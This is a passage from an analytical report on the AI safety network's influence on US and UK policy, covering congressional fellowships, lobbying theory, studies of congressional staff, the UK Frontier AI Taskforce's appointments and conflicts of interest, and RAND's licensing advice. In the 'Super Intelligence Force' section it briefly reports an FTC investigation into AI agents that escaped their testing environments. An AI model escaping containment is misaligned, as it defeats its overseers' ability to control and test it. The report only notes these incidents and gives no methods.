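In April 2026 Banks and Warren introduced a different bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed it, says it would ban by law the export of the most capable chips to foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department would also have to notify Congress 30 days before approving export licences for other advanced chips to countries of concern. Banks got the bill into the Senate's next defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final package, along with two other export bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Congress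 had not yet voted on the package.

The bill that critics connected to a fellow failed, but a successor from the same senator is now close to becoming law. Its cosponsors include Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat. The fellow may have influenced the first bill, but one fellow is unlikely to explain the policy's progress when it has support from both parties.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

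Hosts usually defend themselves by saying that the lawmaker sets the policy. A well-known theory of lobbying suggests that outside help can have a large effect even when this is true.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mostly give allied legislators the time, information and labour those legislators lack. This would explain why studies had repeatedly found lobbyists concentrating on legislators who already agreed with them. If lobbyists bought votes or changed minds, they should spend their time on undecided legislators instead.

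Their argument assumes that legislators must work to influence policy, that they care about several issues at once, and that they and their staff have limited time. Lobbyists, by contrast, specialise in a few issues. The assumption about time is realistic. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, describes staff as overworked and short of policy experience.

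Hall and Deardorff then draw a graph with a legislator's progress on one issue, such as AI, on the horizontal axis and progress on everything else on the vertical axis. A sloping budget line marks the most the office can achieve with its staff, so more progress on AI means less on something else. The legislator picks the point on the line that best fits their priorities. When a lobbyist offers free help, the line moves outward and the office can achieve more than it could before. The legislator's priorities, drawn as a separate set of curves, do not change.

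A fellow can be put into the same picture. Suppose an office has five policy staff who work 10,000 hours a year between them, and it spends 600 of those hours on AI. It then gains a fellow who works 2,000 hours a year on AI alone. What happens next depends on how many of its own 600 hours the office moves to other subjects:

| The office's own AI hours | Fellow's hours | Total on AI | Total on other issues |
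|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (it moves all 600 elsewhere) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 (it moves half) | 2,000 | 2,300 | 9,700 |
| 600 (it moves none) | 2,000 | 2,600 | 9,400 |

Total effort on AI therefore rises to between 2,000 and 2,600 hours, or 3.3 to 4.3 times what it was. At the bottom of that range, the donor has also paid for 600 hours of work on other issues, such as farm policy or veterans' health. Hall and Deardorff call this a substitution effect.

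In this example, most of the increase in AI work comes from the donor restricting the hours to AI. If the donor gave the office 2,000 hours to spend as it liked, and the office kept its old priorities, it would still spend 6% of its time on AI. That would be 720 of its 12,000 hours, only 120 more than before. Paying for an AI specialist raises the total to at least 2,000. A host that actually directs its fellow's work can undo some of this increase by giving the fellow other tasks. Young's office seems to have done this by having a biosecurity fellow work mainly on the senator's biotechnology commission.

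The total can also exceed 2,600 hours. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the recipient has to contribute something of its own to use the help. A fellow who drafts a bill needs a legislative director to read it and a senator to find cosponsors. If other staff move 200 hours from other issues to AI as a result, the total reaches 2,800.

Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will give most help to their strongest allies, seldom help the undecided and never help opponents. They also expect help to go to productive offices, such as those of committee leaders, because an hour of help achieves more there. The 2023 placements look much like this, since fellows went to two committees with a say over AI rules and to senators already writing AI policy.

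However, fellows differ from lobbyists, who choose whom to help and work for the group that pays them. Horizon says that it doesn't steer fellows to particular offices, and the host supervises them. Fellows and lobbyists still both give an office free expert labour on one subject. Hall and Miler later applied the same reasoning to oversight, arguing that lobbyists subsidise legislators who want to challenge an agency, since this takes a legislator a lot of effort and brings little reward. Letters about gaps in export controls, like the ones Banks's office drafted with Warren's, are close to this kind of work.

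This is why saying that the senator decides doesn't settle much. Nobody in Hall and Deardorff's model takes orders from a donor, and a legislator can honestly say that the help only made the job easier. Yet legislators do more on the subjects for which someone can afford to supply help. Hall and Deardorff write, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Authorisation can be sound in every office while access to Congress as a whole becomes less equal.

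### What studies of staff have found

Hall and Deardorff explain how a fellow could matter. Researchers have tried to measure how much staff matter in practice, mainly by following people who change jobs.

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, used House payroll records for 2016 to 2022, covering 732 representatives and roughly 15,000 personal staff. About 2,800 of those staff switched offices. If one office's output falls when an aide leaves and another's rises when the aide arrives, the aide probably contributed to both changes. Kao and Ji estimated that staff accounted for at least 40% of the difference in bills produced between offices above the median and those below it.

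The share fell to between 20% and 25% for bills that got out of committee or passed the House, stages at which party leaders and committee staff have more say. It rose again to about 40% for bills that became law. Personal staff therefore seem to matter a good deal in getting a bill written and less in getting it through the House. This fits the GAIN AI Act, which was easier to introduce than to enact.

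Kao and Ji also studied the ideological content of bills. Representatives accounted for most of the variation on the ordinary left-right scale, while staff accounted for about 80% of the differences between offices on a second scale, which captures less partisan issues. AI bills have often had sponsors from both parties, so staff may have more freedom on them. But Kao and Ji's data stop in 2022, and they did not examine AI separately.

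These figures are hard to apply to fellows for two reasons. First, House payroll records would not include someone whose salary Horizon pays, so fellows probably don't appear in the data. Second, the effect Kao and Ji measure for each aide includes the effect of the aide's contacts. If a lobbyist follows an aide from office to office and hands over draft bills each time, the result counts as the aide's effect. Critics of the network worry mainly about fellows' contacts, and a study of this kind could not separate the contacts' influence from the fellows' own skill.

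Staff may also influence how members vote, though the evidence for this is weaker. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied seven Congresses from 1997 to 2010. They found that members who had employed the same senior aides were more alike in how effectively they moved legislation than their party, seniority and other characteristics would predict. Members linked by senior or policy aides also voted more alike.

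One objection is that aides choose to work for members who already resemble their old bosses. Montgomery and Nyhan planned two checks on this. One looked at members linked only by junior staff, who should have little influence. The other looked at members whose shared aides had not yet moved between their offices, since an aide cannot influence an office before arriving. They could use the second check for effectiveness but not for voting, because members' voting records barely change from one Congress to the next. The finding about votes is therefore less secure. There is also little evidence about influence across party lines, because fewer than 50 of the 12,938 aides worked for both Democrats and Republicans.

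Aides seem to be useful partly because of their experience on Capitol Hill. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) found that House members with experienced staff advanced more bills, although committee chairs and the newest members got most of the benefit. Horizon fellows have technical knowledge but often no policy experience. A fellow might therefore contribute less to a bill's progress than an experienced aide would, but more to its technical content.

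The most cited survey on the subject, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018), covers what staff believe. It was sent in August 2016 to chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the aides who usually make the final recommendation to a member, and received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. The aides estimated what share of their constituents supported each of five policies, and the paper compares their guesses with estimates from large opinion polls.

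Of the aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Estimates from aides who supported a policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy. Fellows could easily make the same mistake and tell a senator that voters share their own view of AI, whether that view is worried or dismissive.

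The survey also included an experiment on influence. Researchers asked half the aides how many of four kinds of people had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a fifth item, a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Aides gave only a total, so nobody had to say whether they had counted the fifth item. The average was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from such a group.

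With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from roughly zero to nearly everyone. Staff can also gain a perspective from a donor's representative without changing a recommendation because of the donation. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues say they did not measure how staff affect policy. Their results support the weaker claim that senior aides' own opinions and contacts influence the advice members get. A fellow is one such contact, and works in the office all year.

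### Why interest and influence look the same

This evidence does little to settle the three claims about fellows. Staff affect what offices produce, so fellows probably do too, but that doesn't show that any particular fellow changed any particular bill.

Offices that ask for fellows are already interested in AI, which makes it hard to tell whether fellows change what their hosts do. Suppose researchers found that half of the offices with a Horizon fellow had introduced an AI bill, compared with a tenth of the rest. A senator who plans to write an AI bill has a good reason to want an AI specialist, and a specialist who can choose between offices has a good reason to pick that senator. The same gap would therefore appear even if the fellows had no influence on legislation. Hall and Deardorff's theory adds to the difficulty because it predicts that help goes to allies. If so, donors' concerns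 should closely match hosts' bills whether or not the help made any difference.

Political scientists faced the same problem decades ago. John Kingdon, who studied how members of Congress decide their votes, noticed that their votes closely matched staff recommendations. He at first attributed this mainly to members and aides with similar views choosing each other. According to Montgomery and Nyhan, he later allowed that staff influence might be greater than he had thought.

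A sudden loss of staff in some offices but not others can help show whether staff affect lawmakers' work. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the organisations that had provided staff to congressional caucuses. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a comparison of the members who led those organisations with similar members of their own party, before and after the change, which found that the leaders became less effective lawmakers once they lost the staff. The leaders hadn't chosen to lose their staff, so the result is harder to explain by differences in which members wanted help.

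### A study that could tell

Horizon's matching process could provide a similar comparison. Most of its fellows receive several offers, so most placements leave at least one office that wanted the fellow but didn't get them. Those offices also showed an interest in AI by making an offer, so comparing them with the hosts would avoid much of the problem with comparing hosts to Congress as a whole.

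A researcher would need Horizon's records of which offices made offers to whom, and would have to decide in advance what to count. Useful measures would include AI bills introduced, amendments, letters to agencies, questions at hearings and the hours that staff spent on AI. To compare the content of bills, the researcher could ask people who did not know which offices had fellows to sort them, for example by whether they addressed catastrophic risk or present harms such as bias. Each office's record from before the offers would show whether offices with and without fellows had been following similar trends.

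Near misses are not perfectly random. A fellow with two offers may choose the senator who seems readier to introduce a bill, which would make fellows look more influential than they are. One remedy is to focus on choices made for an irrelevant reason, such as which office replied first. A lottery would be better. When two offices want a fellow who would be happy with either, Horizon could toss a coin, which would be easy and would make the comparison much more reliable. The comparison could also understate a fellow's effect, because an office that loses out might find a specialist from another programme, or might write a bill with the office that got the fellow, as offices often do.

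The larger obstacle is that Horizon had placed fellows in only 15 congressional offices by November 2025. A standard calculation suggests that a study comparing these with 15 offices that narrowly missed getting a fellow would have a good chance of detecting an increase in the share of offices introducing an AI bill from 30% to 80%. The study would miss an increase to 45% more than eight times in ten, even though an effect of that size would matter. Pooling Horizon's records with those of other technology fellowships, such as TechCongress, would help, but the results would apply to fellowships in general and reveal less about Horizon's.

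A single bill is easier to investigate than a whole programme. Banks's staff would know who proposed putting American buyers first, and an office's successive drafts would show what changed after a fellow commented. An office that released those drafts could establish what work a fellow did on the bill, and partly establish whether the fellow made a difference, without any statistics.

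## Advisers and appointees in government AI bodies

Appointees to an official AI body hold a public title, unlike fellows, who work under a supervisor in someone else's office. Some appointees decide what the body studies, whom it hires and which outside groups it works with. Britain is the main case here. Between April and September 2023, its government created a new AI body, drawing some of its members from the AI safety network, and closed two older advisory groups that had dealt with a wider range of problems.

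### A start-up inside government

The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system trained on an enormous amount of data, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Ministers modelled the body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised the same "agility and delegated authority", meaning that the chair and staff could make many decisions without a minister's approval for each one.

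Ministers named Ian Hogarth as chair in June 2023. Hogarth had founded the music start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He reported jointly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. The announcement mentioned no competition for the post. Hogarth later said he was "asked whether I would do this", which suggests he was approached directly. The job was unpaid, and he did it alongside his existing job.

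Ministers almost certainly knew Hogarth's views. According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, he had written in the *FT* magazine earlier that year of the need to "slow down the race to God-like AI" and predicted that only a catastrophe would wake up the public and governments.

The taskforce had delegated authority but remained subject to ordinary accountability. According to its first progress report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was responsible for the money. Ministers answered to Parliament for the taskforce, and the Treasury applied its usual spending controls. The taskforce passes the authorisation test much more clearly than a Horizon placement does, because elected ministers chose its chair, budget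 and remit.

### Who gained a seat

The same progress report, dated 7 September 2023, renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and named the first seven members of its advisory board:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems.
- Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.
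- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser.
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.
- Matt Clifford, the vice chair, who had co-founded the investment company Entrepreneur First and was Sunak's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit that November.

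Three of the board's seven members were national security officials, so the network did not dominate it. The network was more prominent among the researchers and partners. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who works on alignment, was helping to plan the research programme. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director and kept his university post. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, but also at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

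The department filled staff jobs more openly than board seats, inviting researchers to apply through an online form. Hogarth told a House of Lords committee that he was trying to hire people whom companies were offering ten times as much to stay. That pay gap may explain the mix of staff better than favouritism does. Someone who will accept a tenth of the pay to test AI systems for dangerous abilities probably already thinks the work is urgent, and the network had spent years training and paying such people.

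The taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals, a part of Christiano's organisation that assessed whether AI systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It planned to work with Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and a team at RAND. Only two partners were clearly outside the network's usual circle: Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit whose founders joined on loan to design tests of social effects.

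ARC Evals, Christiano's own organisation, had become a partner of the body he advised. The department disclosed his advisory role and the partnership in the same document, but did not explain whether he had any part in choosing ARC Evals.

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's successor in November 2023, and the Labour government that replaced his renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The body had four names in less than two years, but it survived a change of governing party, so the choices made in 2023 matter more than they would have for a temporary unit.

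### Who lost one

The UK's AI Council had advised ministers since 2019 on subjects from defence to skills and data ethics. In July 2023 the government announced that the council members' terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would take over (*AI Council*, 2023). In September the department closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that worked on how public bodies use data and algorithms. The Record reported that the department did not announce the closure publicly and updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers.

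| Body | How members got their seats | Main concerns | Position by late September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council | Fixed terms of up to three years | National AI strategy, regulation, skills, data ethics, defence | Closed |
| CDEI advisory board | The standard public appointments process | Algorithms already in use, especially in public services | Closed |
| Taskforce advisory board | The department announced names, with no published competition | Risks from the most advanced models, above all to national security | Seven members, with more promised |

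Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had served on the AI Council and was interim chair of the CDEI board when it closed. He told The Record that there had been "no conversation with me" beforehand. Another member, speaking anonymously, said the board kept minutes and its members had a mix of backgrounds. The member understood that officials would in future contact individual experts from a pool when a project needed advice. The department replied that members had been appointed for fixed terms and that it was now "tapping into a broader group of expertise" beyond a formal board.

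The dates don't support the conclusion that the network pushed these people out. In a March 2023 policy paper, a month before it announced the taskforce, the government had already promised to review the AI Council. The CDEI had been drifting for longer. Ministers had once expected to make it an independent body with legal powers, but by 2023 it had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and a former senior official said that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing".

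Lawrence kept some access. He told the Lords committee that he had chaired a group, at the department's request, to feed ideas into the taskforce, and that he was "very supportive" of the general approach. His group had ideas about government call centres but none about defence, and he wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence.

But members of a standing board can raise subjects that ministers would rather avoid, and their minutes show that they did, while experts in a pool wait to be consulted. Specialists in present-day uses of algorithms moved from a standing board to a pool in the same months that specialists in advanced AI gained a board of their own.

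### Hogarth before the Lords

Peers asked Hogarth about both balance and money on 12 September 2023, five days after the department named the board (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, transcript, 2023).

Baroness Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She compared it with the inquiry into human embryology that preceded Britain's fertility law of 1990. Its chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding also doubted whether a team of AI researchers could design safeguards alone, because she thought the great innovations happen where disciplines meet.

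Hogarth asked for patience, saying that he was 11 weeks into the job and that more board members would follow. He said Stokes-Lampard already brought the view of a doctor whose patients arrive having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He described the emphasis on national security as a question of what to do first, since officials were receiving briefings on possible large increases in some risks and the summit was seven weeks away. He added that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to get nothing done.

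This is a fair defence of the first 11 weeks but a less convincing one of the board's design, because adding a philosopher or a welfare-rights lawyer to a board of seven would have taken very little of the researchers' time. It also depends on the other subjects being covered later, but the department was closing the board that specialised in them.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, then asked about Hogarth's investments. He had backed some of the companies whose products the taskforce might examine. Hogarth said that he and the permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, had reviewed all his investments, decided which fell within the taskforce's scope and agreed on steps such as selling shares. He called this "reasonably expensive" and said there was some lunacy in giving up valuable holdings to take an unpaid job.

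The June announcement had outlined that agreement publicly. Hogarth would sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools to make them safe, and regular checks would follow as the taskforce's work changed. The announcement left out the details. Stowell did not know whether the department had published the steps it took and suggested that it should, partly for Hogarth's own protection. Hogarth welcomed the idea but said that the commercial sensitivity of the sales was a reason to wait until they were complete.

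He was still selling his holdings, or had only just finished, nearly three months after taking the post. Under the June announcement, the safeguards were to apply from his first day. He could have met that commitment by staying out of certain decisions until each sale went through, but outsiders could not check whether he did, because they did not know which companies were involved or which decisions he had agreed to stay out of.

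### What The Citizens found

In October 2023 The Citizens, a British nonprofit that reports on democracy and data, published an investigation describing the taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest". The nonprofit used public sources to trace the employers, investors and grants of Christiano, Clifford, Bengio and Krueger, and asked why the government had picked each of them. Byline Times published a shorter version, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

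The claims vary a good deal in how well the sources support them:

| Person | Claim | Support offered | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Advised Open Philanthropy, and shared a home with its executive director, when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, then his employer | Open Philanthropy's own disclosure on its grant page | Six years before the taskforce |
| Christiano | Might still have a financial interest in OpenAI | None; the department did not reply | A question, not a finding |
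| Clifford | Two co-founders of DeepMind, which Google now owns, invested in his company | Press coverage of a 2017 investment | Their own investments, not evidence of "Google money" |
| Bengio | His institute, Mila, received about $10 million from Google in grants from 2016 | Mila's announcements | The money went to a large research centre |
| Krueger | Received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders | A list of five sums, without links | Byline Times says he received it "personally", but grants of this kind usually pay for a research group |

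Most of the ties are probably real, and the first is certain because the funder disclosed it. They are not necessarily conflicts of interest, which arise when an official decision could affect something a person owns or owes. The best example of a conflict is ARC, because Christiano advised a body that chose his organisation as a partner, which The Citizens did mention. Shares in OpenAI would be another, but no one has established that he held any.

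Other links are too indirect to matter much. For instance, the investigation noted that Bengio had sold a start-up to the software company ServiceNow, which works for the British government, and that the Crown Prosecution Service had a £9 million contract with a ServiceNow partner. Nobody showed that Bengio influenced that contract, and the taskforce didn't award it.

The ties to effective altruism raise a different problem, which conflict-of-interest rules can't solve. Krueger's worry about advanced AI could hardly exclude him from every decision about it, since that worry was why the taskforce wanted him. If a body's members share a belief, the answer is to appoint some people who don't. The Citizens came close to making this point when it asked why the government had not picked researchers "with a different outlook".

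Tracing links would also turn up industry ties among the people who lost their seats. Lawrence held a professorship named after DeepMind and had worked on Amazon's supply chain, which doesn't make him an agent of either company. Firms pay for much of the research in this field, so almost any expert will have some link to them. It is more useful to ask which links could have affected a particular decision. The Citizens had no evidence on that, because its sources covered the members' pasts and not what the taskforce did.

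The government's progress report had already stated that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflicts policy, and that the standard rules on later jobs would apply after the appointments ended. This covered the advisers as well as the chair. But when the investigators asked what the policy meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a stake in OpenAI, the department did not respond. A one-page register of the board's interests would have answered most of the investigators' questions.

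### Christiano in Washington

Six months later Christiano was the subject of a similar dispute in the United States. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a federal science agency with a reputation for neutral technical work. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, particularly for abilities that could threaten national security.

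The technology news site VentureBeat had reported in March that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. Its sources feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity, and one alleged that the department had rushed the hiring.

The complaint came from civil servants who would have to work with Christiano, which gives it some weight. But the sources were anonymous, so how many people shared their view, or whether anyone left, is hard to know. Christiano was also well qualified, having led alignment work on language models at one of the companies whose systems the institute would test. He had a more direct tie to another such company, Anthropic, as a trustee of the body that elects part of its board, and he gave up that role to join the government.

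British and American critics objected less to Christiano's competence than to his selection by a minister without a visible competition. A competition might well have produced the same result, but it would at least have let NIST's staff see who else had applied and why he had won.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by late 2026 the most senior seats on AI belonged to a quite different group. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

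- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the force (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All six are serving officials, and none is an AI researcher or came from the AI safety network.

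The network's standing has fallen in other ways too. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the FTC under Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The British government welcomed METR, formerly ARC Evals, as a partner in 2023, but an official who helps to run American AI policy is now investigating it.

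The network's subjects have lasted better in government than its people have. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report's three topics are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Hogarth's taskforce had started with the first two, and the third is close to the network's worry about loss of control. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

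There are at least two possible explanations for this. The network's arguments may have spread so widely that officials hostile to its members now accept them, or the incidents, such as agents escaping from tests, may have made the subjects unavoidable whatever anyone had argued. The second explanation doesn't require the network to have had any influence, and it is difficult to tell the two apart from outside.

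In Britain, by contrast, the Labour government inherited the institute, renamed it and kept it, probably because it was by then a working part of a department, with staff and a budget. The Super Intelligence Force has neither a budget nor a basis in law, so a future president could end it as quickly as Trump created it.

### From Downing Street to Anthropic

People also move from government to AI companies. In 2025 Sunak, who had launched the taskforce and the institute, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from an official watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. Its letter, *Business appointment application* (2025), describes his case in unusual detail.

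The committee described Sunak as the driving force behind the 2023 summit and noted that some of his policies could have benefited a company like Anthropic. The Cabinet Office, however, knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. As prime minister, he had met the company at a roundtable in May 2023 and perhaps at large events, but never alone. He told the committee that Anthropic had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see his job at Anthropic as a reward.

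It was more worried about what he might do for Anthropic next. The government had signed a cooperation agreement with the company in February 2025, which included work with the AI Security Institute, and it was still debating how to regulate AI. The committee thought that if Sunak contacted the government on Anthropic's behalf, people would see it as lobbying whatever he intended. Its conditions for two years after he left office were that he should not:

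- lobby the government for Anthropic or use his contacts to help it;
- advise it on bids or contracts with the government;
- initiate any contact with the government on its behalf;
- go beyond advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister.

Anthropic agreed in writing. Sunak left office in July 2024, so these limits ran out in July 2026. A ban on using confidential information from his time in government has no end date, and a separate ban on paid lobbying still applies to him as a member of Parliament.

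The letter is a good example of disclosure. It gives the risks, the facts the committee relied on, the conditions and the company's reply, and the committee's practice was to publish such letters once the job was public. The committee relied heavily on what Sunak and Anthropic told it about the role, so the letter can't prove that he kept to the terms. Still, the public learned far more from it about a former prime minister's part-time job than the Lords committee could find out in 2023 about the investments of a serving taskforce chair.

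### Open recruitment, balance and declared interests

Critics who call the appointees unelected are making a weak point, because ministers authorised all the government roles described here and nearly all advisers are unelected. The better criticisms concern the other three tests.

The British government promptly published its advisers' names and partners but did poorly at disclosing their interests. The CDEI's public appointments process offers a model for equal access, because people with rival views can at least apply for an advertised post. The taskforce did not have time to use this process before the summit, but that excuse no longer applied after November 2023, because the institute was meant to last.

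Developers of open models and trade unions also had a case for a seat. At the Lords hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases its models openly, welcomed Hogarth's appointment but complained that the government was concentrating on models from "two, three or maybe four companies" in the San Francisco area. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, launched its own AI taskforce in the same week as the advisory board and planned to draft a bill on AI at work and lobby for it. The unions could make their case in public, but only from outside, while the members of Hogarth's board could speak to the chair the prime minister had chosen.

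How easily outsiders can contest a body's work depends on its powers. Hogarth's taskforce tested models and gave advice but could not license or ban anything, so Parliament had time to object before its work bound anyone. The Super Intelligence Force has also made no rules so far. Bloomberg, which Stan cites, reported that the force's first meeting discussed no new laws or regulations. Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. If the White House publishes the science advisers' report well before then, people who had no seat will be able to respond while their response can still make a difference.

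## Private briefings and advice from funded think tanks

Fellows and appointees hold posts, so the public can usually find their names. But when someone from a think tank or campaign group briefs an official for half an hour and hands over a few pages, the public may never learn that they met. Advocates of every kind give such briefings. The AI safety network's briefings have attracted more suspicion than most because one funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for AI research at several of the think tanks that officials were consulting in 2023.

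### How private advice works

Officials often ask outside advisers for help. According to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a spokesperson for the think tank RAND said its researchers had contributed to President Biden's AI order "in response to requests from policymakers". In other cases the adviser makes the first approach, by emailing offices until one agrees to a meeting or by sending staff a paper they didn't ask for. The difference matters for authorisation, because an official who asks for help has at least decided that they want it.

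Advisers may provide anything from a slide deck to finished legal text. After a general explanation of why computing power matters, an aide still has to work out a rule. If the adviser instead supplies a clause requiring a licence above a certain amount of computing power, the aide can paste it into a bill, including the threshold the adviser chose.

Private briefings and advice from think tanks rarely leave a public record. Congressional offices don't have to publish a list of their visitors or the papers those visitors leave, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, and lobbying law covers only some of these contacts. Even with a committee's staff, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had no register to consult when he wanted to know in 2024 what RAND had done for the Biden administration. He asked RAND itself to list its meetings, as the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds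 Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) records.

An official who receives private advice is free to ignore it, check it, copy it or publish it. The most useful check is to show it to someone who disagrees with it, which is awkward if the adviser has asked for confidentiality, as a RAND researcher did in April 2023.

### RAND's licensing proposal

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and then held senior technology posts in the Biden White House. He has long-standing ties to effective altruism. In a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum, which Fox News quoted, he said that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence", and that contractors and think-tank experts could influence government from outside.

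The speech is good evidence that Matheny saw advice as a route to influence, though a careers adviser at a public policy school might say much the same. RAND's spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny wanted to encourage "talented young people to embrace public service" and believed that sound policy needed a wide range of views.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, another $10 million in May to study biosecurity. Matheny could spend both gifts as he saw fit. He split the April money between a technology policy training programme and a research fund for information that policymakers need, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the AI order. Its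 *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) shows that Matheny used some of this money for a research centre on China and for RAND's graduate school. Smaller gifts followed, the last of them recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), and brought the total to more than $40 million.

The money was discretionary, so Open Philanthropy left the choice of individual studies to a person it had picked, knowing his views.

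On 19 April 2023 a senior information scientist at RAND emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for Congress to require licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, and wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already received it. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

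Politico published the story six months later. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the researcher had wanted the document kept private "because it was not yet final". He said the money from Open Philanthropy had not influenced RAND's recommendations, and that RAND "has strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes."

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their own licensing plan before the public learned of the email. Nobody has shown that their staff read RAND's proposal.

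RAND also argued for licensing in public. Matheny recommended it on 22 June 2023 as one of five witnesses at a House Science Committee hearing. The others included Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, an investor from Lux Capital, and Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The committee published the transcript as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), along with written answers that Matheny and three of the others gave to later questions. Opponents of licensing could therefore challenge RAND's position from June.

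They could not contest the April text, though, and most of the consequences of a licensing scheme depend on its wording. A licence required only for the largest models would affect a handful of companies, while a lower threshold could stop a university from releasing its own model. Forty aides could study those choices in the spring, but the people a licence would bind could not.

### The October 2023 executive order

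In October 2023 Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that the institute's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action that the White House would take the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October.

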